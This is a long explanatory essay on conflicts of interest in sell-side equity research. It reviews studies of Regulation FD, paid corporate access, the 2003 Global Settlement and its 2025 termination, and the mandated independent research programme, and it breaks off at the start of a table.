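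The increase was larger when analysts mentioned in their reports that they had recently met management, and smaller for companies that regularly made public disclosures. Both results support the view that the extra information came from private conversations, although the researchers could not observe what anyone said. In surveys and interviews, securities lawyers who knew the case said that the decision had made executives less worried about liability for what they said in private.

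The additional private information was more likely to be good news, and companies seem to have shared it with more than one or two analysts. The effect lasted for about four years and faded after the SEC resumed enforcement of the rule in 2009. Ali and colleagues also found no significant difference between the amount of selective disclosure after the decision and before Regulation FD, and concluded that the decision had reversed the rule's effect. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because imprecise estimates can hide a real difference. But the rise in 2005 and the later decline are hard to attribute to a stock-market crash, so they make it more likely that Regulation FD caused at least part of the original fall.

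### AT&T and recent enforcement

In March 2021 the SEC sued AT&T and three of its investor-relations executives over private calls to analysts at about 20 firms. The complaint alleged that AT&T learned in March 2016 that weak smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue below analysts' forecasts for the third quarter in a row. The executives allegedly gave analysts internal sales figures to persuade them to lower their forecasts. The average forecast fell to just below the revenue AT&T reported in April.

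This is the final stage of the walk-down, in which analysts lower their forecasts until the company can beat them. The executives wanted to reach analysts whose forecasts were inconveniently high, so the alleged disclosures were not a reward for flattery. But an analyst who cooperated would have both helped management and become more accurate, as in Ke and Yu's data.

AT&T denied that it had disclosed anything material and non-public, and said that the SEC had not cited any analyst on the calls who believed otherwise. Analysts who depend on such calls have little reason to accuse the company, and admitting that they received inside information could get them into trouble too. In September 2022 a judge declined to decide the case for either side without a trial. That December, AT&T settled for $6.25 million and the executives for $25,000 each, without admitting or denying the charges.

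The text of the general rule has changed little since 2000, and the version in force in July 2026 was last amended in November 2011. But the SEC's overall enforcement has declined. Jones Day's *SEC Enforcement In Financial Reporting And Disclosure* (2026) counted only seven cases against public companies or their executives over faulty accounting or disclosure between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of that fiscal year. All seven involved alleged intentional deception. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reported a further fall in total enforcement actions, from 456 to 348.

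Regulation FD cases have always been a small part of the SEC's work, so these totals don't show how actively it is enforcing the rule. If executives thought the agency had lost interest in such cases, they would probably tell analysts more in private, judging by the years after the Siebel decision.

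## Private meetings and paid corporate access since 2000

Regulation FD limits what executives may say in private but lets them choose whom they meet. *What Do Investors Ask Managers Privately?* (Park and Soltes, 2017) cites a consultancy's finding that the average listed company held 114 one-on-one meetings with investors in 2015. Brokers' analysts arrange many such meetings for their clients. Management can therefore reward or punish an analyst by granting or refusing these meetings, even if it tells her nothing important.

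### What a lawful answer can be worth

An executive may disclose a fact that is not material, even if it happens to complete a listener's "mosaic". In one of the meetings that Park and Soltes studied, an investor asked a biotechnology company whether it would make its finished product in the same plant as the doses for its trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer is yes:

- The investor already knows from public inspection records that the plant can make 10,000 doses a month.
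- She expects each dose to sell for $500.
- First-year sales therefore can't exceed 10,000 × 12 × $500 = $60 million.

If other forecasts average $90 million, she has a good reason to sell. Most shareholders would have learned little from hearing that the company would use the same plant.

Park and Soltes had a research associate sit in on meetings at two companies in 2015 and 2016, posing as a member of the management team, and write down more than 1,200 questions. At the biotechnology company, 26 different investors asked how much cash the company had at the time, rather than at the date of its last published accounts. Answering might have broken Regulation FD. The researchers did not record the answers, because possessing them could have caused legal problems.

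On the companies' public earnings calls, nobody asked for such an update, and the questions were considerably more positive. Studies of call transcripts may therefore miss much of the criticism that executives hear. Both companies had agreed to let an outsider listen, so they were probably more careful than most companies.

Becht, Franks and Wagner (2025) used language models to analyse notes on 4,700 private meetings between Aberdeen Investments, a large asset manager, and companies whose shares it held. Aberdeen supplied the notes and had the right to comment on drafts of the paper. According to *What Do Investors Learn in Private Meetings?*, a summary of the research, 67% of the information was "soft", meaning qualitative and open to interpretation. A remark about how a new manager is settling in would be hard to call material, but it could still help someone who knows the business.

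Companies judge for themselves what is material, and regulators rarely hear what is said in private meetings. *Behind Closed Doors* describes an experiment in which 133 investor relations officers decided what to disclose in such meetings. Considering first whether the information was material, as professional standards recommend, made them disclose more selectively. Bengtzen (2017) argued on legal grounds that nobody should expect Regulation FD to deter selective disclosure in private meetings.

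### A company that refused to travel with its critics

*Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (Soltes, 2013) uses a large US company's records of every private contact between its managers and sell-side analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. The company shared the records on condition that it not be named. There were 75 contacts, 85% of them by phone. Of the 27 analysts who covered the company, 16 had at least one contact. Researchers relying on public sources would have found only about a fifth of the contacts.

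Under an internal policy, the company's managers would not travel, go on road shows or take part in events with analysts who rated its shares unfavourably. The policy did not mention phone calls. The company described this rule itself, whereas studies of forecasts and transcripts had to infer freeze-outs from patterns in the data.

No analyst had a negative rating on the company that year. About 80% of the ratings were "buy" or "strong buy" and the rest were neutral. Soltes suggests that analysts may have kept their ratings at neutral or above to avoid the penalty. That is plausible, but negative ratings are rare at most companies, so their absence among 27 analysts is weak evidence. Because no analyst rated the company negatively, the records also contain no example of it enforcing its policy.

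Analysts with a "buy" rating were 27 percentage points more likely than those with a neutral rating to have a private contact in a given month. Soltes found no clear advantage for "strong buy" ratings. The company may have cared more about avoiding critics than about rewarding its greatest enthusiasts, but the sample is too small to be sure. The chance of a contact was also higher for analysts whose employers had helped the company raise money, at 41% compared with 13% for the others.

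The conversations did not clearly make forecasts more accurate. The average error fell from 3.8% before a contact to 3.6% in the analyst's next forecast, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts took an average of 26 days to update their forecasts, which suggests that most had not called to get a number. Among forecasts updated within a week, the error fell from 4.0% to 3.4%, but the statistical evidence for this is only moderate.

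Private contact also let analysts speak to 15 executives, including the heads of regions and product lines, while only four were available on the public calls. Some analysts wrote reports about their meetings, which advertised to clients that they had access to management. Five analysts arranged seven events, mostly road shows, at which 93 investors met management one-on-one. These five accounted for 28 of the 75 private contacts.

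Soltes also interviewed four research directors, who together supervised more than 800 analysts. One told him that written research had become much the same everywhere and that corporate access was "the main thing we can now do to really distinguish ourselves." The interviews suggest that the company's dealings with analysts were not unusual, but they do not show how many other companies had a policy against critics.

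### Do investors profit from meetings?

Investors would have little reason to pay for meetings if they learned nothing from them. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) uses another company's records of 935 one-on-one meetings with 340 institutions between November 2004 and March 2010, and compares them with the institutions' quarterly reports of their shareholdings.

When investors who had met management that quarter increased their holdings by one standard deviation more, the share's return relative to similar shares was 4.2 percentage points higher the next month. The effect is very large, but the estimate comes from 57 months of returns for one company, and its standard error implies a plausible range of about 1 to 7 points.

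To check whether skilled investors simply get more meetings, Solomon and Soltes looked at the same investors in quarters when they had not met management. In those quarters, the investors' trades no longer predicted returns. The difference between the two sets of quarters just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference between investors who had met management and all those who had not was far from significant.

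Investors may also ask for a meeting because they have already discovered something. Solomon and Soltes therefore looked separately at meetings at conferences, where neither the company nor the investor chose the date, and found a similar effect. Investors could still decide whether to attend, so the test only partly addresses this problem.

Only hedge funds' trades improved. If executives had been telling everyone they met what next quarter's earnings would be, pension funds and mutual fund managers should have profited too. Hedge funds may have asked better questions or had more facts to combine with the answers. Executives may also have told them more, though Solomon and Soltes think deliberate favouritism is unlikely, because the company said it wanted to build relationships with long-term shareholders.

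Bushee, Jung and Miller (2013), in *Do Investors Benefit from Selective Access to Management?*, studied many more companies, using 7,668 presentations at broker-hosted conferences from 2003 to 2008. Anyone could usually watch the presentations online, but about half of the conferences also scheduled private sessions for guests. Some held one-on-one meetings throughout the day, and others a small-group "breakout" session straight after the presentation.

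Bushee and colleagues used this difference in timing to test whether the private sessions affected trading. They compared trading during the conference with trading at the same hour a week earlier, then compared that change with the change at conferences without private sessions. Trades became larger both before and after the presentation when there were one-on-one meetings, but only afterwards when there were breakout sessions. A general rise in interest in the company would not follow the timetable of the private sessions so closely.

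Trades around one-on-one meetings were also in the right direction on average, predicting the share's return over the next three days. Bushee and colleagues could not see who was trading, so they estimated potential profits rather than the profits of particular guests. Their study covers far more companies than Solomon and Soltes's, but its data don't link named investors to meetings.

### The analyst who hosts the conference

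Analysts can also learn from the conferences their firms host. In *Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research*, Green and colleagues examined 2,749 conferences that 107 brokers hosted from 2004 to 2010. The host's analyst often moderates the questions and leads the private meetings, and rival analysts rarely attend.

When an analyst upgraded a company that their broker had hosted at a conference, the share price rose by 3.15% over two days, compared with 2.06% after other analysts' upgrades. Much of that gap arose because hosts tended to be large brokers writing about smaller companies. After adjusting for such differences, the gap was 0.35 percentage points, or 0.68 for upgrades made in the three months after a conference. The price did not later reverse, which it would have done if investors had merely overreacted to a well-connected analyst.

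Some analysts covered the same company both for a broker that hosted it and for one that did not. Their rating changes moved the price by 0.66 points more when they worked for the host. Lasting differences between analysts therefore cannot explain the gap, although the comparison depends on only about 870 rating changes.

Hosts' earnings forecasts were 5% more accurate than other analysts' in the three months after a conference. Soltes found no clear gain, but the average error in his sample fell from 3.8% to 3.6%, which is also an improvement of about 5%. His 173 forecasts were too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Forecasts also tend to improve as results approach, so some of that fall would probably have happened without any contact.

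Green and colleagues found no significant evidence that analysts who hosted companies at conferences were more optimistic than other analysts. They concluded that analysts get access by providing a useful service rather than by flattering management. However, a company can decline an invitation from an analyst who rates it "strong sell", and that analyst would then not be counted as a host. No host in the sample repeated a "strong sell" in the three months after a conference. Companies may require only that an analyst not be hostile, which would barely affect a comparison of average optimism.

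### How brokers sell meetings

A road show begins when an analyst persuades a company to give her clients a day or two of its executives' time. Her brokerage firm chooses which clients attend, arranges the schedule and often pays for the travel. The clients later reward the firm through their broker votes and commissions.

Brokers therefore have a reason to offer meetings to clients who trade a lot. In Solomon and Soltes's records, investors with high turnover were about 5 percentage points more likely to meet management in a given quarter than those with low turnover, when the average chance was 4.3%. Bushee and colleagues cite research that found brokers' commissions rose in the week after they hosted a conference.

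An analyst who loses access to management has fewer meetings to sell. Cen et al. (2020) found that both sell-side and buy-side employers valued this access. They also found that it partly reflected skills that ordinary performance measures miss, so employers may not be paying for connections alone.

The best estimate of what institutions pay for corporate access comes from a 2010 Greenwich Associates survey cited by Bushee and colleagues. According to the survey, corporate access earned a third of the part of commissions that institutions used to compensate brokers. If that part was half of all commissions, the proportion Australian investors reported for research in 2025, corporate access would account for a little over $1 billion of the nearly $7 billion in commissions that institutions paid on US share trades that year. This is only a rough guide, because it combines proportions from different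 countries and years.

### British and European limits on payment

The United States has done little to restrict this trade, but British regulators objected to how fund managers paid for it. Managers pay trading commissions with their clients' money, so savers were paying for introductions that the managers might otherwise have bought themselves. In June 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) stopped managers from using those commissions to pay for corporate access. Managers could still meet companies, but they had to arrange the meetings directly or pay for them with their own money.

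The EU went further in January 2018 with MiFID II, a set of rules for investment firms that also applied in Britain. Managers had to pay for research separately from trading, either with their own money or from a research account with a set budget. They generally had to pay for private meetings too, because a valuable free service from a broker could count as an inducement to trade with that broker.

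Both authorities have since loosened the rules on research. From August 2024 the FCA let managers combine payments for research and trading again, under conditions such as a research budget, and in May 2025 it extended the option to pooled funds. A 2024 EU directive made a similar change, which member states had to apply from June 2026.

Limiting payment for meetings can weaken an analyst's motive to please management, because her employer earns less from each meeting she arranges, but the company still chooses whom to meet. When fund managers approach companies directly, investor relations officers decide whom to admit, and a fund that has criticised management may find it no easier to get a meeting than a critical analyst would.

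### Was the dependence removed or moved?

Regulation FD appears to have reduced the private information that analysts received, at least while executives expected the SEC to enforce it. Analysts still depended on management, both for useful detail from private contact and for the meetings they offered to clients. Bushee and colleagues report that investor conferences grew substantially after the rule, but the rule may not have caused the growth. Brokers already sold access before 2000 and had other reasons to look for services that rivals could not copy.

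Analysts' remaining dependence on management may be worse for people who read only the reports. In Lim's model, some optimism makes a forecast more accurate because management rewards it with information. If management rewards a favourable rating with a road show instead, the broker earns commissions and its largest clients get the meetings, while other readers get the bias without a more accurate forecast. Evidence that brokers learn from the conferences they host reduces this concern, since some of what they learn reaches their published research.

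Solomon and Soltes suggest publishing transcripts of private meetings, as companies already do for earnings calls. Everyone could then read the answers, but a company could still exclude its critics and would probably say less to those it admitted. A public list of whom executives had met would be less intrusive and would make exclusion easier to detect. China has a partial precedent. Park and Soltes note that the Shenzhen Stock Exchange requires listed companies to report site visits.

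## Before and after the settlement, and how it ended

The Global Settlement targeted pressure from bankers and did not address companies' control over access to management. It bound only twelve banks, while Rule 2711 bound the whole industry, so researchers can compare those twelve with firms that faced only the rule.

### "Buy" ratings were already falling

In *Securities Research* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Six of them examined how optimistic analysts' ratings were, and five of those found fewer positive ratings after the reforms, more negative ones, or both.

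One of the five was by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), who counted ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. During the boom, "buy" ratings came to outnumber "sell" ratings by 35 to 1. From the middle of 2000 the proportion of "buys" fell steadily, and the ratio of "buys" to "sells" dropped to 3 to 1.

That fall began almost two years before the SEC approved Rule 2711 and nearly three years before the banks settled. Share prices were collapsing, and from 2001 Congress and regulators publicly questioned analysts' ratings, so some of the decline would probably have happened without any new rule. After Rule 2711, the sanctioned banks cut their "buy" ratings more sharply than other firms did. But these banks were also under investigation, and the data end four months before the court approved the settlement.

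### Comparing sanctioned banks with other banks

A "difference in differences" is a way to separate the effect of a rule from other changes at the same time. The researcher subtracts the change in a group the rule did not affect from the change over the same period in a group it did. Here, both groups of banks went through the crash and the arrival of Rule 2711, but only one group settled. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the settlement.

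Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, made this comparison with ratings from 1998 to 2009. They subtracted the median rating on each share from each analyst's rating. They defined affiliation bias as how much higher this difference was for affiliated analysts than for unaffiliated ones.

In a summary of the study, Larocque reports that affiliation bias at sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81% after the settlement, while affiliated analysts elsewhere remained strongly biased. She gives no percentage for the other banks, so the example below assumes their bias fell by 10% and sets each group's bias before the settlement at 100.

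| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned banks (published) | 100 | 19 | −81 |
| Other banks (invented) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Difference in differences | | | −71 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 81 points to the settlement. In the example, 10 of those points would have disappeared without the settlement, which leaves 71. If bias at the other banks had fallen by 40%, the settlement would account for only 41. The 81% is also the largest fall the researchers estimated, so the true effect may well be smaller.

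Most earlier researchers counted analysts as affiliated only if their bank had underwritten the company's shares. Corwin and colleagues also included analysts whose bank had underwritten the company's debt or advised it on mergers. These banks had fees to protect too, and putting their analysts in the unaffiliated group would have hidden some of the bias.

The remaining bias at sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Newly hired analysts showed none, and by the end of 2009 the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, both existing and newly hired analysts favoured clients throughout. Larocque suggests that the sanctioned banks had changed their culture, hiring or training.

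Corwin and colleagues conclude that the settlement gave the sanctioned banks stronger reasons to avoid biased ratings, and that the industry-wide rules did little to reduce bankers' influence at large banks that had not settled. The difference between the two groups of banks supports this, but it does not show which part of the settlement worked. The sanctioned banks had to separate analysts from bankers, but they had also paid large penalties and had their e-mails published in newspapers. Regulators did not choose these banks at random. A bank that had been through such a scandal might have hired more careful analysts even without the new restrictions.

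The comparison could also understate the effect of the settlement's terms. SEC staff told GAO that some other firms had voluntarily adopted them, which may have reduced bias at those firms too and narrowed the gap between the two groups.

### Why other studies reached different answers

In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that after the reforms, affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. This looks better for the industry than what Corwin and colleagues reported, but a large improvement at the sanctioned banks could hide continued bias at other banks. Kadan and colleagues studied brokers as a whole, and the sanctioned banks did most of the investment-banking business, so the sanctioned banks' analysts probably made up much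 of the affiliated group.

The periods also differ. Kadan and colleagues' data on the reforms run from September 2002, after Rule 2711 but before the settlement, to December 2004, so they measured only the combined effect of all the reforms in the early years.

Guan, Lu and Wong (2012) compared 1998–2001 with 2004–07. According to GAO, they found that analysts at sanctioned banks became less optimistic than other analysts about the same shares, giving fewer favourable ratings and more unfavourable ones. Corwin and colleagues found a change in the same direction, but Guan, Lu and Wong measured relative optimism rather than favouritism towards clients. A bank that lowered all its ratings equally would look less optimistic than its rivals while still favouring its clients.

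Boni (2005) was the exception among GAO's six studies. She divided the sanctioned banks' ratings into high, medium and low, and found that they had become more optimistic. GAO notes that she did not adjust for differences between analysts. New rating scales may also have affected her result, because many firms had replaced five grades with three. If a bank rates 20% of the shares it covers "strong buy" and 40% "buy", then merges the two grades, the proportion in its top grade rises from 20% to 60% even though no analyst has changed her mind. Larocque reports that the new scales did not explain her team's results.

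Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017), in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, used other countries as the comparison group. They studied analysts whose employers were advising the company on a merger or acquisition. These analysts' extra optimism in the 180 days around a deal's announcement fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere. The evidence was mixed for the 90 days before the announcement.

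Comparing American analysts with foreign ones controls for a worldwide stock-market crash, but it cannot separate the effect of the settlement from that of Rule 2711, because both were American. The weaker result before the announcement also counts against the claim that the reforms worked, because outsiders may not yet know that the analyst's employer is working for the company and so have less reason to suspect a favourable rating.

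### Forecasts became less optimistic everywhere

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, studied forecasts of annual earnings for 7,315 companies from 1996 to 2006. They divided the period at Regulation FD and at the announcement of the draft settlement in December 2002.

| | Before Regulation FD | Between the two | After the settlement's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
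| Average forecast bias, as a share of the share price | 1.72% | 1.97% | 0.41% |
| The same bias on a $20 share | 34 cents | 39 cents | 8 cents |
| Observations in which the company's earnings fell | 37% | 45% | 27% |
| Analysts per covered company | 8.21 | 8.23 | 8.88 |

The median forecast was too high in every year before the settlement, but almost exactly right for 2004, 2005 and 2006. The average remained slightly too high, which can happen when a few companies do far worse than analysts expected.

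The improvement was similar for all analysts, which can be reconciled with the finding that bias persisted outside the sanctioned banks. Corwin and colleagues studied ratings, and measured how much more optimistic affiliated analysts were than others. That gap does not change if every analyst becomes less optimistic by the same amount. A general fall in optimism would also fit the finding by Clarke, Khorana and colleagues (2006), which Hovakimian and Saenyasiri cite, that the settlement had no effect on relative bias in forecasts.

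But a general fall is weak evidence that the settlement itself had an effect. Most of Rule 2711 took effect in July 2002, only five months before the draft settlement. The economy was also recovering, so fewer companies had the falling earnings that make forecasts look too optimistic. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri allowed for economic growth and still concluded that the settlement had a larger effect than Regulation FD. However, economic growth is a crude guide to company profits, and their data cover only one recession and one recovery.

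### Fewer "buys", but not clearly better advice

When analysts rate nearly every share "buy", investors learn very little from that rating and a lot from a rare "sell". Consistent with this, Kadan and colleagues found that after the settlement, optimistic ratings became less frequent and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more frequent and less informative.

Overall, though, ratings became less informative. The three-grade scale may be part of the reason, because an analyst could no longer show that she preferred one "buy" to another. Analysts may also have lost information about companies that they used to get from banking work.

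Other studies in GAO's review disagree about how useful ratings became. Cliff (2007) found that share prices reacted more strongly to "buy" and "sell" ratings after Rule 2711. Three teams, including Kadan and colleagues, found that investors reacted to changes in ratings either less strongly than before or about as strongly. Three studies tested whether following the ratings had become more profitable, and only Chen and Chen (2009) found that it had. Guan and colleagues found that forecasts by investment banks' analysts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts.

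The evidence is better that analysts' ratings came to match their own forecasts. An analyst who expects high earnings relative to the share price should usually give the share a better rating. Barniv, Hope and colleagues (2009) used analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate what shares were worth, and compared these estimates with the average recommendation. Before Regulation FD, shares that looked better value on analysts' forecasts tended to have worse ratings. This relationship weakened after Regulation FD and reversed after the 2002–03 reforms. Chen and Chen also found that after Rule 2711, ratings followed forecasts more closely and depended less on how much money a company was raising.

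Both tests assume that analysts value companies the way the researchers do. If analysts had changed their methods after the internet boom, their ratings might have moved closer to the researchers' estimates without becoming more honest.

### Departing stars and "top picks"

The settlement stopped the sanctioned banks from paying analysts out of banking revenue, and many of their best-known analysts left the business. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2015), a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a difference-in-differences analysis and concludes that the departure of members of *Institutional Investor*'s All-American team led to a loss of underwriting business in the industries they had covered. The loss was greater for IPOs than for share offerings in general, and greater where the departing analysts were better.

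The public loses little when one bank loses business to another. But the thesis also reports that companies paid more to raise money through IPOs underwritten by the affected groups, especially if the companies were hard to value. It attributes this to worse research, which is plausible, since good analysts can explain an unfamiliar business to investors. But investors might also have paid less for the shares because a famous analyst was no longer promoting them, in which case part of the extra cost to companies was a saving for their new shareholders.

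Analysts who stayed began to get around the three-grade scale by naming "top picks" among the many shares they rated "buy". Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 top picks by 113 brokers from 1999 to 2016. Top picks were more likely than other "buys" to be shares of investment-banking clients, yet they had more investment value and generated more trading.

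The bad picks were more likely to reflect the broker's business interests. Institutions could tell good picks from bad, but private investors could not. Gokkaya, one of the researchers, explained that institutions pay for direct access to analysts and so learn much more than the report contains. The same divide existed at CSFB, where analysts told large clients what they really thought of stocks they rated "buy".

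Analysts did suffer for their bad picks. Over the following year, share prices reacted less to their upgrades and downgrades, and they were more likely to move to a lower-ranked broker. These consequences come too late to help a private investor who has already bought the share.

The study shows that institutions used top picks better than private investors did. It is weaker evidence that institutions gained more from the settlement itself, because they already had an advantage before 2003. GAO cites De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), who found that the biased ratings named in the settlement had transferred wealth from individuals to institutions.

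### Did the settlement reduce coverage?

SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda blames the settlement for a decline in research, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. He says it is "not a coincidence" that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004 (Uyeda, 2025, *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*).

A plausible explanation is that banks had less reason to cover small companies whose shares rarely trade once they could no longer let bankers influence research budgets or the choice of companies. Such companies bring in little commission, and investment-banking fees had previously helped pay for research.

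The timing gives the claim little support, at least at first. In Hovakimian and Saenyasiri's data, the average covered company had slightly more analysts in 2003–06 than before. The number of companies each analyst covered fell from about 18 to 14, but nearly all of the drop came between Regulation FD and the settlement. These averages leave out companies that had lost all their analysts, so they do not rule out a loss of coverage among the smallest companies.

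Other events could have reduced coverage. Gomes and colleagues found that analysts turned away from small companies after Regulation FD. The European rules of 2018 cut what many fund managers spent on research, and Uyeda himself mentions the burden of European and British rules. Several of the sanctioned banks have merged or closed.

A good test would compare sanctioned banks' coverage of small companies with other firms' coverage, before and after 2003. Uyeda cites no such comparison. Cook, who also supported ending the settlement, attributes the decline to "a variety of factors". The settlement may have contributed, but the claim that it caused the decline remains unproven.

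### How well the banks complied

GAO also looked at whether firms had followed the rules. The independent monitors generally found that the sanctioned banks were complying with the settlement, and by August 2008 every bank had certified that it was. FINRA examined their compliance 36 times from 2005 to 2010 and found deficiencies in eight of those examinations, five of them concerning disclosure. In one of the more serious cases, a bank's firewall failed for nearly nine months to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers.

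Over the same period, FINRA examined firms' compliance with the industry-wide research rules 791 times and found deficiencies, mostly minor, in 309. It took ten enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking. Five were against sanctioned banks, largely for inadequate disclosure. Of the five against other firms, three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. The numbers of enforcement actions are tiny, but they fit the evidence that banking pressure persisted at firms that had not settled.

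FINRA and SEC officials told GAO that the small number of cases showed the reforms were working. The low count is weak evidence, because a regulator finds fewer violations when it looks less often, and FINRA's yearly examinations under the research rules had fallen from 221 to 65. Analysts can also favour a client without violating any procedure. Corwin and colleagues found strong bias at the other banks during these same years.

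Most of the people GAO interviewed thought the reforms had helped. Some pointed out that analysts' pay could still depend on the bank's total profits, which include banking fees, and that analysts and bankers could always talk outside the office.

### From the 2010 changes to the end

The original judgments allowed the banks to ask for changes after five years, and in 2009 they did, arguing that the industry's rules now gave comparable protection. On 15 March 2010 Judge Pauley approved all but one of the changes. He rejected the one that would have let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a lawyer or compliance officer present, calling it counterintuitive because it would undermine the separation between them.

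The banks still had to house analysts and bankers separately and keep bankers out of decisions on research budgets and coverage. Analysts and bankers could discuss the merits of a proposed deal only if a chaperone from the legal or compliance department was present. Analysts also had to be able to give the bank's approval committee their views on a deal without the bankers working on it in the room.

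GAO objected that investors received different protection depending on which firm wrote a report. It recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to extend the remaining terms to the whole industry, and the SEC agreed. FINRA was reluctant because the terms would be costly for small firms that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

Rule 2241 replaced Rule 2711 in 2015. According to Cook, it forbids bankers to review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and forbids analysts to solicit banking business. Firms must maintain barriers that insulate analysts from bankers, but they can decide when a chaperone is appropriate. The rule is broader than the settlement in other ways, since it covers all material conflicts of interest, including those unrelated to banking, and prohibits firms from giving research to some clients before others.

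The sanctioned banks remained under both sets of restrictions for another decade. In June and December 2025 they asked the court to end the remaining terms. The SEC consented on 5 December, saying the change was in the public interest. According to NYU Law's database, Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request in the Merrill Lynch case on 16 December.

### The dispute over ending it

Levitt, the former SEC chairman, objected on 21 December in a *Wall Street Journal* article titled "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". According to Cook, who replied in January 2026, Levitt argued that the other rules were inadequate and was particularly concerned about the loss of chaperones.

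Cook and Uyeda answer that the settlement was always meant to be temporary. Its terms came from an enforcement case, so the public had no chance to comment on them as it does on a proposed rule. The terms bound only the sanctioned banks that survived, whereas Rule 2241 covers the industry and FINRA can revise it. Uyeda expects the change to lower the banks' costs and lead them to cover more companies.

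Uyeda and Cook are a little generous in describing the rules that have replaced the settlement. Uyeda presents the requirement that analysts certify their views as a development since 2004, but the SEC adopted it in February 2003, before the banks settled. Cook also relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was passed in 2002. Regulators imposed the stricter terms on the sanctioned banks even though these measures already existed. Rule 2241 is the main new protection.

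Both sides cite FINRA's cases over the planned IPO of Toys "R" Us, a toy retailer, which was never completed. In December 2014 several banks settled allegations that their analysts had helped to solicit the business. Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) explains that no analyst attended the bankers' pitch meetings. FINRA objected that analysts had offered their views while the banks were competing for the deal.

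Levitt cited an analyst's conduct at a firm outside the settlement as an example of what could happen without its restrictions. Cook replied that FINRA had also punished several banks covered by the settlement over the same offering. The settlement had not prevented misconduct at those banks, and FINRA had not needed it to punish any of the firms.

Cook is right that the cases do not show that the settlement's restrictions were essential, but they don't prove the restrictions useless either, since FINRA's own ban on soliciting business had failed to stop the same conduct. Judging which set of rules worked better would require knowing how often analysts at each kind of firm broke its rules.

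The study by Corwin and colleagues bears more directly on the dispute. From the settlement until 2009, strong bias remained at the banks that had not settled, which were subject only to industry-wide rules. That supports Levitt, but the rule in force then was Rule 2711, and the data end six years before Rule 2241. If the sanctioned banks improved because they hired and trained analysts differently, their ratings may stay unbiased without the old restrictions. If chaperones and separate budgets reduced the bias, it could return as banks relax them.

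FINRA has not yet amended Rule 2241, which now serves this purpose. Its *Notices* up to late October 2026 include amendments to its corporate financing rules and a consultation on firms' communications with the public, but no amendment to that rule.

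## The independent research that banks were made to buy

Regulators separated analysts from bankers to make the banks' own research more honest. The Global Settlement also required the sanctioned banks to buy research from firms with no investment-banking business and offer it free to their customers for five years. The first ten banks had to spend $432.5 million on it. Two more banks settled in 2004 on substantively the same terms, according to GAO. *Independent analysts run out of funds* (Scott, 2009) put the final total at more than $450 million.

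The SEC said the requirement was meant to give individual investors access to objective advice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will investors benefit from independent stock reports?*, Wall Street had previously designed its research for institutions and corporate clients and left individuals out.

### Why private investors don't pay for research

A report costs about the same to produce whether ten people read it or a million. Suppose an analyst costs $400,000 a year to employ (an invented figure). An independent firm could cover that by charging 40 institutions $10,000 each or 8,000 private investors $50 each. The institutions are much easier to find and bill.

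Reports are also easy to pass on. Heaney, in *Has independent research come of age?* (2011), quotes a bank analyst who published a contrarian report in 2009 and within half an hour got a call from an investor who was not on the distribution list. The investor's e-mail trail showed hundreds of other recipients who weren't on the list either. Spitzer later compared independent research to online news. "People want the content, they don't want to pay for it," he told Reuters, as quoted in Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades*.

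Institutions do pay for independent research, partly because few others have it. One fund manager told Heaney that such research was more useful the more niche it stayed. An independent firm that sold its best ideas to the public might therefore lose its best-paying clients. The settlement avoided this problem by making banks pay for reports that their customers received free.

### How the consultants chose suppliers

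Each bank had an independent consultant with the final say over which research to buy. The SEC announced the first consultants in November 2003. Under the SEC's 2004 terms with Deutsche Bank, both the bank and the regulators had to accept the consultant, and the regulators had to approve the fee. The consultant must not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterwards.

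Suppliers could not do any investment banking or compete directly and significantly with the bank as brokers. The bank needed contracts with at least three of them at a time. In choosing among eligible firms, the consultant had to consider:

- any other conflicts of interest, real or apparent
- whether some companies needed more than one independent report
- whether the supplier had enough other clients and revenue to be independent of the bank
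- how useful the research was to customers, including how much they actually used it
- the quality and accuracy of the supplier's past research
- the experience and reputation of its staff
- the cost

The 2009 Practical Stock Investing blog post *Will Wall Street stop providing research from “independent” sources?* suggested that perhaps the reports only had to be independent, not good, and joked that a bank would be crazy to send clients to outside research better than its own. The settlement's terms address most of these concerns, since the consultant, not the bank, chose the research and had to consider its accuracy. But the terms set no minimum standard and did not say how to weigh quality against cost.

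They also allowed rather weak substitutes for independent analysis. A statistical summary of many analysts' ratings counted as independent research if an unaffiliated firm compiled it, even though some of those ratings could come from analysts at investment banks. However, the bank could not print such a summary as the only outside rating on a customer's statement. If no supplier covered a company, the bank could keep publishing its own report alone, provided it had asked the consultant to look for another supplier.

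### Ratings that arrived after the trade

The programme began on 26 July 2004, according to *Future of Independent Research* (2004). The Deutsche Bank terms specify what a private customer would receive at each point:

| Occasion | What the bank had to provide |
|---|---|
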